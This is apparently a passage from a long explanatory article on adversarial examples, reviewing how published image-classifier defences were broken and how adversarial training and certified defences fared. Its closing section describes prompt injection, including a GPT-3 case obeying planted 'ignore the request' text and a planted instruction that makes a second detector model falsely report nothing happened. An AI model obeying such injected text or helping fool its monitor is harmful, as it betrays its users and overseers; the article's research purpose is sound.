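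However, an attacker need only average the gradient over a fresh random sample of the possible versions at each step, rather than try them all. The attack that produced the 3D-printed turtle worked this way. The differences between versions largely cancel, leaving whatever helps the attack on most of them. Averaging reduced accuracy to zero against the resizing defence, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the classifier misclassified it all ten times they tested it.

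Researchers still use averaging as a test, but it removes only the random part of a defence. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes that averaging won't correct for a defence that always points the attacker in the same wrong direction.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long computations. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN clean up an image in many small steps, each starting from the result of the one before. The gradient of the whole process multiplies one factor per step, so it can become too small or too large for an attacker to use. A hundred factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 2 give about 10³⁰.

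A change of variables can avoid the long computation. Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. Given an input x, the defence searches for the z whose picture is closest to x, and classifies that picture instead. The attacker can skip this search and look for a harmful z directly, by minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ measures how far the classifier is from making the desired mistake and c balances the two aims. The result looks like x and fools the classifier. It is also a picture that the generator can produce, so a perfect search would return it unchanged.

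An attack using the generator's own pictures succeeded on every digit against an idealised Defense-GAN, with changes about 1.5 times as large as an undefended classifier required. It failed against the real Defense-GAN because the imperfect search shifts even those pictures slightly. Athalye and colleagues then returned to a substitute gradient, calculated as if the clean-up left the image unchanged, and succeeded on 45% of digits. Part of Defense-GAN's score, the best of the seven defences, therefore came from a flaw in its search. The same substitution reduced PixelDefend's accuracy under attack from a claimed 46% to 9%.

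### Signs of a faulty test

Designers could have noticed many of these problems without inventing a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if the attack used in a test is working properly:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. An attack that takes many steps and corrects itself should find anything that a single step finds, so it has probably become stuck.
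- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so the extra information must be misleading the attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images. Without a limit, an attacker can replace the whole picture, and no classifier should survive that.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Random changes are a very inefficient way to fool a classifier, so if 100,000 of them turn one up, a working gradient attack should have found it first.
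- A larger bound doesn't increase the attack's success. Every change allowed under the smaller bound is still allowed under the larger one.

Several of the broken defences had shown these signs in the papers that introduced them. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples made for another model. An attack with no limit on how much it could change the image fooled the classifier protected by the strongest version of Defense-GAN less than 5% of the time. Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, ran all five checks on adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed level.

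A classifier's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a classifier that compresses its input images kept 78.8% accuracy against a white-box attack that used the true gradients. Its accuracy fell to 48.8% under a black-box attack and to 1.0% under an attack that used gradients from a substitute network.

Passing the checks for obfuscated gradients is weaker evidence than failing them. Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat passing as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence based on random noise that passes all five checks but still depends on obfuscated gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter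 of degree and proposes measuring it directly, partly because designing a special attack for every suspicious defence takes so long.

### One success is enough

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one working method to break a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no method will work. The defender cannot show this by trying every image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 brightness values, and a bound of 8 on the 0–255 scale allows up to 17 settings for each, so a single photograph can have about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions. Every practical test covers only a tiny fraction of them, chosen by the tester's search method.

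A defence's measured robustness therefore depends heavily on the tester's choices. Two attacks might each leave a classifier with 50% accuracy but fool it on different images, so an attacker who tries both would reduce its accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and counting an image as safe only if it survives them all. They also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, because a defence that raises the time needed to find an adversarial example from one second to ten hasn't made the classifier more robust.

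A defence needs to be tested with an attack designed for it, but this doesn't remove the asymmetry between attacker and defender. The neighbour-distance detector's designers had tried to evade it themselves and reported no success. Their attack got stuck because an image's nearest neighbours change as the image is altered, and the gradient doesn't account for this. Athalye and colleagues instead used an ordinary attack that ignored the detector and pushed the classifier to high confidence in the wrong label. The detector passed 97% of the resulting images as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

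A mathematical proof could in principle cover all the permitted images at once. Two other papers at the same conference offered defences with proofs, and Athalye and colleagues left them out of the study.

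## Why did defences keep failing once the fault was known?

After 2018 most designers knew about obfuscated gradients, and many attacked their own defences before publishing them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose designers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then broke all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

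### The testing rules of 2019

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) had already given designers a set of rules drawn from earlier failures. One was that a designer should begin with a threat model precise enough for an experiment to disprove the claim that the defence works. An attacker who fools the classifier with a larger change than the threat model allows has learned something useful but hasn't broken the defence.

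The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883. Cryptographers follow it by publishing their algorithms and keeping only the keys secret. A defender can keep parts of a classifier secret too, if they are easy to replace and an attacker can't work them out by sending inputs. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet this standard, but a fixed list added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

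The designer then has to try to break the defence. Running existing attacks with their usual settings is of little use, because those attacks were tuned to other defences. Random testing is no substitute either, because an attacker searches for failures deliberately. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Carlini and colleagues give designers a long checklist, which includes publishing their code and trained model, trying attacks that use no gradients, and doubling the number of steps to check that an attack has finished. But they warn that the list is "neither necessary nor sufficient". A worthless defence could satisfy every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known, did not satisfy them all. The noise-based defence that passed all five checks for obfuscated gradients was later broken,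 which supports their warning.

### Thirteen defences that had passed their own tests

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences, each built on a different idea, from papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. They broke these defences with existing techniques. Many of the designers had tested their defence with an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, but had not adapted the attack to their own. The designers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the findings.

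One of the defences, k-Winners-Take-All, changes which values each layer of the network passes to the next. It keeps only the largest, for example the top tenth, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly. The designers intended this, because it leaves an attacker without a useful gradient.

They tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with a transfer attack, which uses adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network. On CIFAR-10 photographs with a perturbation bound of 8/255, they reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network with the new component and 50.0% for one that also had adversarial training. The transfer attack was unlikely to show that the second figure was too high, because even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half of the time.

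When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the network's scores around an image, they saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient describes only the stretch on which the image lies, so it misses how the scores change across the jumps. The new attack instead estimated the average slope over a wider area around the image, using 20,000 random changes at each of 100 steps. These changes were typically about as large as the bound. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone keeps over 40% accuracy at this bound, so adding the defence had weakened it, as adding thermometer encoding had.

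"The Odds are Odd" is a detector. It assumes that random noise disturbs the classifier's scores more on an adversarial example than on an ordinary image. If z_y is the score of the label that the classifier chose and zᵢ the score of another label, the detector computes

(z_y − zᵢ on the image itself) − (average of z_y − zᵢ on noisy copies).

The detector measures how far noise reduces the chosen label's lead over each other label. It rejects the image if the reduction is too large for at least one of them.

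Suppose the detector flags any image whose top label loses more than 3 points of its lead when noise is added. On an ordinary photograph of a dog, "dog" leads "cat" by 8 points without noise and 7 with it, a loss of 1, so the image passes. Projected gradient descent alters a photograph of a cat so that "dog" has an abnormally large lead of 30, which noise cuts to 12, a loss of 18. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label, so "dog" leads by only half a point. Noise then puts "cat" ahead by 6, a loss of 6.5. The detector catches both attacks. The designers also tried an attack that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, but it still produced abnormally large leads. They claimed to detect 71.4% of adversarial examples.

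Tramèr and colleagues gave the attack a different goal. They picked an ordinary photograph from another class, such as a real dog, and altered the cat until its whole list of scores resembled the dog's, by minimising

‖z(x′) − z(x_dog)‖².

The top score for the altered cat image now led the others by an ordinary margin. Images altered this way always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When the attack also matched the scores on noisy copies, the detector caught none.

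Some of the mistakes were much subtler. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected one defence to survive, because its designers seemed to have done everything right. It had a separate detector for each label, and only the detector for the predicted label could reject an image. When the designers tested it, their attack wasted some of the permitted change to the image on the other detectors, which could not reject the image. An attack that aimed at one wrong label at a time cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

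### Can a program do the attacker's work?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand and that no automated tool could fully test defences. They argue, informally, that for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it but is still weak against others. One of the thirteen teams whose defences they tested had done this by accident. Their network took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm. On paper this gives back the same number, but with a computer's limited precision it made the gradient unstable. The defence failed once the attackers removed this step.

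In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) noted that some papers had tried to follow the 2019 rules and still overstated their results. They blamed the number of choices left to the tester. Their program, AutoAttack, removes those choices by running four attacks with fixed settings, and it counts an image as safe only if all four attacks fail.

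The first attack is a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. It starts with a step size of twice the bound. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and goes back to the best image so far.

The second uses the same search with a different loss. In its basic form this is

−(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

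where z_y is the score of the correct label. If "cat" is correct and the top three scores are 9, 7 and 5, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. If the network's scores are a hundred times larger, it is still −0.5. Inflated scores, which had made defensive distillation look strong, therefore make no difference. AutoAttack aims a version of this attack at nine wrong labels in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

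Croce and Hein ran the program on 49 defended models without random components. All but one were less accurate under its attacks than their designers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. The variety of attacks mattered, since one network had 89% accuracy against the first attack but 0% against the second.

AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RobustBench* and that *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes as the most widely used of its kind. The leaderboard excludes three types of defence:

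- Classifiers whose gradient is generally zero, for example because they round their inputs. Attackers can use a substitute gradient, but it has to suit the particular defence.
- Classifiers that make random choices. Their answer to the same image can vary, so even robust accuracy needs a different definition, and averaging the gradient isn't always enough.
- Classifiers that run a search of their own on each image, as Defense-GAN does. Computing a gradient through the search is very expensive or impossible.

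The organisers accept that these rules may shut out a good idea. They preferred a narrower list with figures that people could trust.

k-Winners-Take-All shows how far a standard test can get. Its designers reported 52.4% for an adversarially trained model that Croce and Hein tested. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues got it down to 7.4% by restarting Square Attack 30 times. The hand-made attack left 0.16% on a model of the same kind. AutoAttack had exposed the false claim but not the full weakness. It now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, since an attack without gradients shouldn't find much that they missed.

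The two camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test, and RobustBench invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues accept existing attacks as a sanity check. Their argument also rules out less than they claim, because it shows only that no attack fixed in advance can be enough. It doesn't apply to a program that studies each defence and writes a new attack for it.

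Language models have begun to break published defences. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave agents the defences' papers and code and asked for adversarial examples. Together, the agents broke 87% of a set of defences rewritten as teaching exercises but 37% of those in their original research code. Claude Opus 4 was the best single model on the research code, breaking 30%, and models have improved a good deal since. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, report that an agent devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones against language models.

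### Sabre and the minus sign

Designers can also use a standard test as an excuse to stop testing. In 2024, IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference, accepted a defence called Sabre, which filters an image before classifying it. Its designers wrote that it withstood adaptive attacks. By this they meant that AutoAttack did no better than projected gradient descent, but they had designed no attack against Sabre itself.

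Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, points out that some of the published results could not have come from a working test. Sabre's reported accuracy stayed at about 93% even when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn every image into the same grey square. On a set of speech recordings, reported accuracy rose from 84% without an attack to 96% under one. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 rules and a screenshot of the Sabre paper, and it identified both problems.

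He then broke the defence, the designers changed the code, and he broke it again, four times in all. The results are for CIFAR-10.

| Version of the code | Why the designers' attack failed | What Carlini changed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The test replaced a usable gradient with a poor substitute | Removed the substitute | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Added a substitute gradient | 0%, on a model he trained himself |
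| Third | Another rounding step made the gradient zero | Skipped the step while searching | 0% |
| Fourth | Steps along the gradient made the images easier to classify | Reversed the direction of the steps | 4% |

The fourth version is a classifier in Carlini's talk that started at 92% accuracy. The designers' own attack raised its accuracy to 100% on the sample he used. Carlini reasoned that going in the opposite direction should lower it, so he put a minus sign in front of the step size, and accuracy fell to about 5%. He doesn't know why the gradient pointed backwards.

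Sabre's designers replied that the filter acts more strongly on noisier images, so an attacked image may come out cleaner than an ordinary one. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and had left attacks designed against Sabre itself to future work. Carlini answered that hundreds of papers already offer protection against a fixed list of attacks.

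The same fault has appeared in newer kinds of defence. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews 2025 work on defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a generator that removes noise step by step. These defences' apparent robustness collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly.

### Weak tests, reviewers and a hard problem

The thirteen-defence study is good evidence that designers attack their own work too weakly, since the tools that broke these defences were already well known. The designers need not have acted in bad faith. People look for bugs that make their results worse, as most bugs in research code do, but a bug in an attack makes the defence look better, and a designer who has spent months on that defence has little reason to suspect one.

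Reviewers should catch such errors, but Carlini thinks they find near-perfect robustness more tempting than a small improvement. He notes that the same conference had accepted another defence with a flawed test the year before. Two papers are too few to show how reviewers behave in general, but GPT-4's success with a screenshot suggests that Sabre's reviewers had enough information to object.

Correction after publication is also slow. In the first version of the AutoAdvExBench paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) remark that researchers don't usually count breaking a single defence as a contribution, which is why the well-known attack papers each break eight or more. Checking defences takes a lot of work too. They selected 211 papers with published code and, after a few hours' work on each, could run the defences from only 46.

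Carlini suggests in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that the problem may be too hard, because the attacker has full access to the model and controls every pixel. Difficulty explains why few defences work. It doesn't by itself explain why so many designers believed theirs did, but it makes weak tests much more harmful. Suppose researchers try 100 ideas, of which 5 work, and a careless test passes those 5 and a fifth of the other 95. Of the 24 apparent successes, 19 are false. If 50 of the ideas worked, the same test would yield 60 apparent successes, of which only 10 would be false.

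## What protection did image classifiers gain in the end?

Adversarial training is the main exception to this record of failure. It attacks the classifier throughout training and teaches it the correct label for each altered image. If an attacker may change every brightness value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 8/255, an ordinary classifier gets none of the photographs right, but the best classifiers trained on attacks get about three quarters right. The three-quarters figure comes from tests, so a better attack could lower it. Certified defences come with proofs, which cover less but also hold against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

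### Training on attacks

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, S for the set of permitted changes, and E for the average over images. The attacker solves the inner part by finding the change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible, and the trainer solves the outer part by finding weights that keep this worst loss small. If the worst loss for an image is small enough, no permitted change can fool the network on it, whatever method the attacker uses.

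In their CIFAR-10 experiments, each training step has two parts. The program first holds the weights fixed and alters each photograph in a batch with seven steps of projected gradient descent, within a bound of 8/255, to make the model misclassify it. It then updates the weights using the altered photographs and their correct labels.

Suppose the network gives a photograph of a frog a 90% probability of being a frog. The loss is about 0.1, so ordinary training would barely change the weights. Seven attack steps lower the probability to 5% and raise the loss to 3, so training adjusts the weights to correct a much larger error. The next time the program trains on the same photograph, it creates a new alteration, because a different one may now do the most harm.

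Danskin's theorem gives a reason to expect this procedure to lower the worst-case loss, even though the worst change depends on the weights, which training keeps updating. If the functions are smooth, the gradient at the worst change is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because networks aren't quite smooth and the attack finds the worst change only approximately, but the loss under attack fell steadily in the experiments.

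Training on altered photographs prepared in advance works much less well, because they are the worst cases for a different network. A network can learn to label all of them correctly and still have adversarial examples of its own. Mądry and colleagues point out that projected gradient descent reliably fooled networks trained on attacks made against similar networks.

Adversarial training can also fail when the attack used in it is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step fast gradient sign method and a large bound on the changes to each image, it learned to handle the narrow range of changes that this attack produces. It did poorly on ordinary images and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The method can work with a small bound, because one step then produces nearly the same changes as many steps.

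Researchers still pursue one-step adversarial training because the stronger multi-step kind takes much more computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a one-step method that collapsed in about half of its runs. With a safeguard added, none of the four runs collapsed, and they kept 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is respectable for a small network, though a multi-step method still did better.

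The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on strong attacks, some that could learn to classify unaltered images gave every image the same label. A boundary between classes that stays some distance from every training image is more complicated than one that only separates the images, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

### From 44% to 74%

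In 2018, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks by Athalye and colleagues. The leaderboard RobustBench lists Mądry and colleagues' model at 44.04%. It tests models with AutoAttack and records results from stronger attacks when its maintainers know of them. The table shows the highest entry from each year with a new record, as of April 2026.

| Year | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Images added for training |
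|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | None |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Real |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | Real |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | Real |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

Most of the gain since 2020 depended on additional training images. Among classifiers trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, the best result rose from 57.14% in 2020 to 58.09% in 2024. Two 2020 entries share a network design, and the one trained with extra real photographs scored 65.87%, compared with 57.14% for the other.

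Image generators later supplied the extra pictures. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) reports 60.6% with synthetic images alone, slightly more than the 2019 record, which used extra real images. Improving the synthetic images helped more than adding more of them. A mid-sized network reached 63.38% with 100 million images from an older generator. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) raised this to 67.31% with 20 million images from a newer generator, although longer training also contributed. With 50 million images and a larger network, the same method reached 70.69%.

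The leaderboard also allows a rough comparison of the effects of network size and image count. With a million synthetic images, a small network kept 56.66% accuracy and a very large one kept 64.20%. In a separate set of entries with 100 million images, the same two designs kept 58.50% and 66.10%. The larger network added about 7.5 percentage points in both cases, while using a hundred times more images added about 2.

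At least two published figures are higher than 73.71%. One is 75.28%, which the leading network scored under AutoAttack with an extra component called MeanSparse. An attack with substitute gradients, of the kind that broke the rounding defences, reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the network's score without the component. *VanillaBench*, which uses the AutoAttack figure, still calls the MeanSparse version the most robust model.

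The other result seems more solid. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, presented by Wu, Song and colleagues in 2025, reached 74.97%, though it isn't on the leaderboard. It used ordinary adversarial training on a vision transformer, a design that needs a lot of data. The starting model scored 71.31%. A larger model added 0.9 points, three times the training added 1.2, and a larger model with five times the training added 3.7. Nobody seems to have published an adaptive attack on the result, but the method has no rounding, noise or clean-up step that would obviously hide the gradient.

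High reported robustness deserves more suspicion when the defence has an unusual design. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) cut one such defence's accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. Attackers also make mistakes, and an earlier version of their report overstated the drop because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the bound.

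### A ceiling near 90%

To find out how far more computing could take adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data. They then fitted the loss under attack to

A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the fit determines. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. Better synthetic images lower E, but even with perfect ones the formula predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%.

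According to the formula, earlier record holders were too large for the amount of data they had. A network with 79 million weights then beat the previous 267-million-weight design by about a point, with the same amount of training computation. But the formula also suggests that getting close to the ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as the record network needed. That would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

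The ceiling is below 100% because some attacks change a photograph so much that it no longer clearly shows the original object. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked photographs that their best network had got wrong, and the researchers judged 727 of these invalid for that reason. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong label. If people would have got all the other test photographs right, their average score would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

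Limiting the change to each pixel to 8/255 evidently doesn't always keep the right answer the same on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, although a small bound was supposed to guarantee this. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with patterns that look like noise to people. A network trained on attacks resists many of these patterns, so the attacker may have to draw something that looks like the wrong object.

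Three people from one research team are a very small sample, so the close match with the formula may be partly luck. Invalid images don't explain why the network does worse than people. Without them, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, but the estimate for people rises to 96.46%, and the gap stays at about 17 points.

### The cost on ordinary images

Mądry and colleagues' network labelled 95.2% of unaltered photographs correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues argued that ordinary classifiers rely partly on patterns that are useful but fragile. If they are right, we should expect some loss of accuracy, because adversarial training discourages a network from using those patterns even though they help with unaltered photographs.

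*VanillaBench* measures how much accuracy on unaltered images is lost by 186 robust models from the leaderboard, as of July 2026. Besides CIFAR-10, it covers CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the losses in percentage points.

| Dataset and bound | All robust models, against the best ordinary model | All robust models, against ordinary models of similar design | Ten most robust, against the best ordinary model |
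|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The comparison with similar designs more fairly measures how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, since the best ordinary models often use newer designs. It is only approximate, because about half of the matches use a related network rather than the same one.

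The six-point difference in accuracy means more than 12 times as many mistakes, since the best ordinary model misclassifies 5 in 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and the 2024 record holder misclassifies 63.

More training data reduces this loss of accuracy and also improves robustness. One of Wu and colleagues' networks, trained only on CIFAR-10's photographs, correctly classified 77.2% of ordinary images and 56.9% of images attacked with projected gradient descent. With nine synthetic images for every real one, the figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Part of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and robustness therefore comes from a shortage of training images.

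### A proof from random noise

A test gives an upper bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy, whereas a proof gives a lower bound. One network on the leaderboard has both. Its designers proved that it labels at least 32.24% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly under any change within 8/255, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so a stronger attack could lower that figure by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, it labels only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly. Proofs also depend on the software that checks them, and Talluri mentions a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established checking programs.

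Most methods of proof must trace a change to the image through every layer of the network, which becomes impractical for large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this by using only the network's outputs. The network labels many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and the method returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

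Let pA be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the most common label stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

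The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, "cat" and "dog". An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the centre of the noise by δ, but the old and new clouds of noisy copies overlap. We know that the network says "cat" for 90% of the old cloud, but not which copies make up that 90%. Cohen and colleagues worked out which arrangement would lose the most "cat" answers when the cloud moves. It is one in which a flat boundary, at right angles to δ, separates the "cat" copies from the "dog" copies. The share of "cat" answers then falls to

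Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ converts a position back into a probability and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. A change of size 0.5 leaves at least 61% for "cat", which still wins. At 0.7 the guaranteed share is only 45%, so "dog" might win. The share reaches 50% at 0.64, which is the radius. Nothing in the argument depends on how the attacker found δ or how the network works inside.

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker could change one value by 163 out of 255, or about 400 values by 8 each. The usual bound allows a change of 8 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, a distance of about 1.74, which is well outside the guarantee. If the attacker changes every value equally, the guarantee covers changes of up to 2.9 out of 255. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius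 covers less than half a brightness level per value.

The proof guarantees that the label won't change, but not that it is correct. Increasing the noise can enlarge the radius, but also hides detail the network needs. On ImageNet, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 gave 49% of photographs a correct label with a certificate, and labelled 67% correctly when nobody attacked. For the best classifier at a radius of 3, these figures were 12% and 44%.

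Certification is also slow, because nobody can compute pA exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 110 seconds for an ImageNet one. Each certificate still had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A label without a certificate needs only about 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but with that few copies the classifier declined to answer for 12% of ImageNet photographs. An attacker who can't change the label may still be able to make the classifier decline.

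### Changes outside the bound

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of changes used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images in which each pixel's brightness could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier remained accurate against changes up to that limit, but its accuracy fell sharply just beyond it.

Other kinds of change also reduce accuracy. Talluri describes a study of 16 models under nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which accuracy against the worst attack for each model was below random guessing. Accuracy can fall that low because random guesses are sometimes right, while an attacker can choose the method most likely to cause an error. In Talluri's own tests of leading models, average accuracy across several kinds of change was 23.5 points higher than accuracy against the worst kind.

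*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models on plainly visible changes, such as coloured geometric masks, blurred or damaged pictures, and drawings of the same objects. Six people recognised over 93% of a sample of masked photographs, even with the heaviest masks. Training a network on masked images helped it with masks of other shapes but not with masks in new colours, which suggests that it had learned to ignore particular colours rather than masks in general.

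Larger models did better in this study. The attack success rate, here the share of correctly labelled images that the change made a model get wrong, fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size and by 3 for each tenfold increase in training images. The second figure probably overstates the benefit of more data, since the models with more data also tended to be larger. The changes weren't tailored to each model, so a determined attacker would presumably succeed more often.

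### Progress or a plateau?

Compared with other defences, adversarial training is a success. It raised accuracy from zero to about 74% against an attacker who knows everything about the network. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy under attack in 2017, and years of stronger attacks have reduced this by less than two points, while many rival defences fell to zero. Adversarial training probably lasted because its designers trained and tested it with the strongest attack they had, and because they claimed only modest accuracy, against image changes up to an exact limit.

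The record looks much worse as a solution to the original problem. Bartoldson and colleagues call CIFAR-10 a "toy" dataset and worry that if even it remains unsolved, protecting much larger models may be impractical. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 22 points from 2018 to 2020 and by fewer than 8 over the next four years. On CIFAR-100, the best entry on RobustBench has 42.66% accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* found no model newer than 2024 on the leaderboard, though researchers may have moved to other problems. Wu and colleagues' result shows that accuracy under attack could still rise.

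The protection that 74% provides depends on who chooses the photograph. If the attacker has to alter one particular picture, the defence will often stop the attack. An attacker who can use any picture needs only one from the quarter on which the defence still fails, and can find it by testing the attack on their own computer first.

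## How did image classifiers become the comparison for agents?

The first people to describe prompt injection compared it with an attack on databases. The comparison with image classifiers became common in 2023, when researchers who had spent years breaking defences in computer vision began to attack language models.

### A name from database security

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted an experiment with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. He asked it to translate an English passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to ignore the request and reply with a taunt. GPT-3 replied with the taunt, and did so again after he added a warning that the passage might contain tricks.

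The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Others may have coined the term independently. The Economist credits it to him "and others", in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes in *Why AI systems might never be secure*.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection. If a website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into a database command, a visitor can type a "name" that ends the command early and adds another, such as one that deletes the customer table. Programs built on GPT-3 had the same weakness, because developers combined their own instructions with other people's text in a single prompt.

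Databases have a reliable remedy, the parameterised query. The program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never executes the text as a command. Willison hoped that language models could have a similar remedy. Niel Thiart pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already took instructions and input separately but still followed instructions placed in the input. By April 2023 Willison thought an equivalent would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build on existing models.

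Some people suggested asking a second model whether an injection had occurred. Willison's post includes an example by Marco Buono in which the planted text also contains an instruction for the second model to report that nothing happened, and the second model follows it. Carlini and Wagner had beaten detectors of adversarial images in much the same way, with images that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

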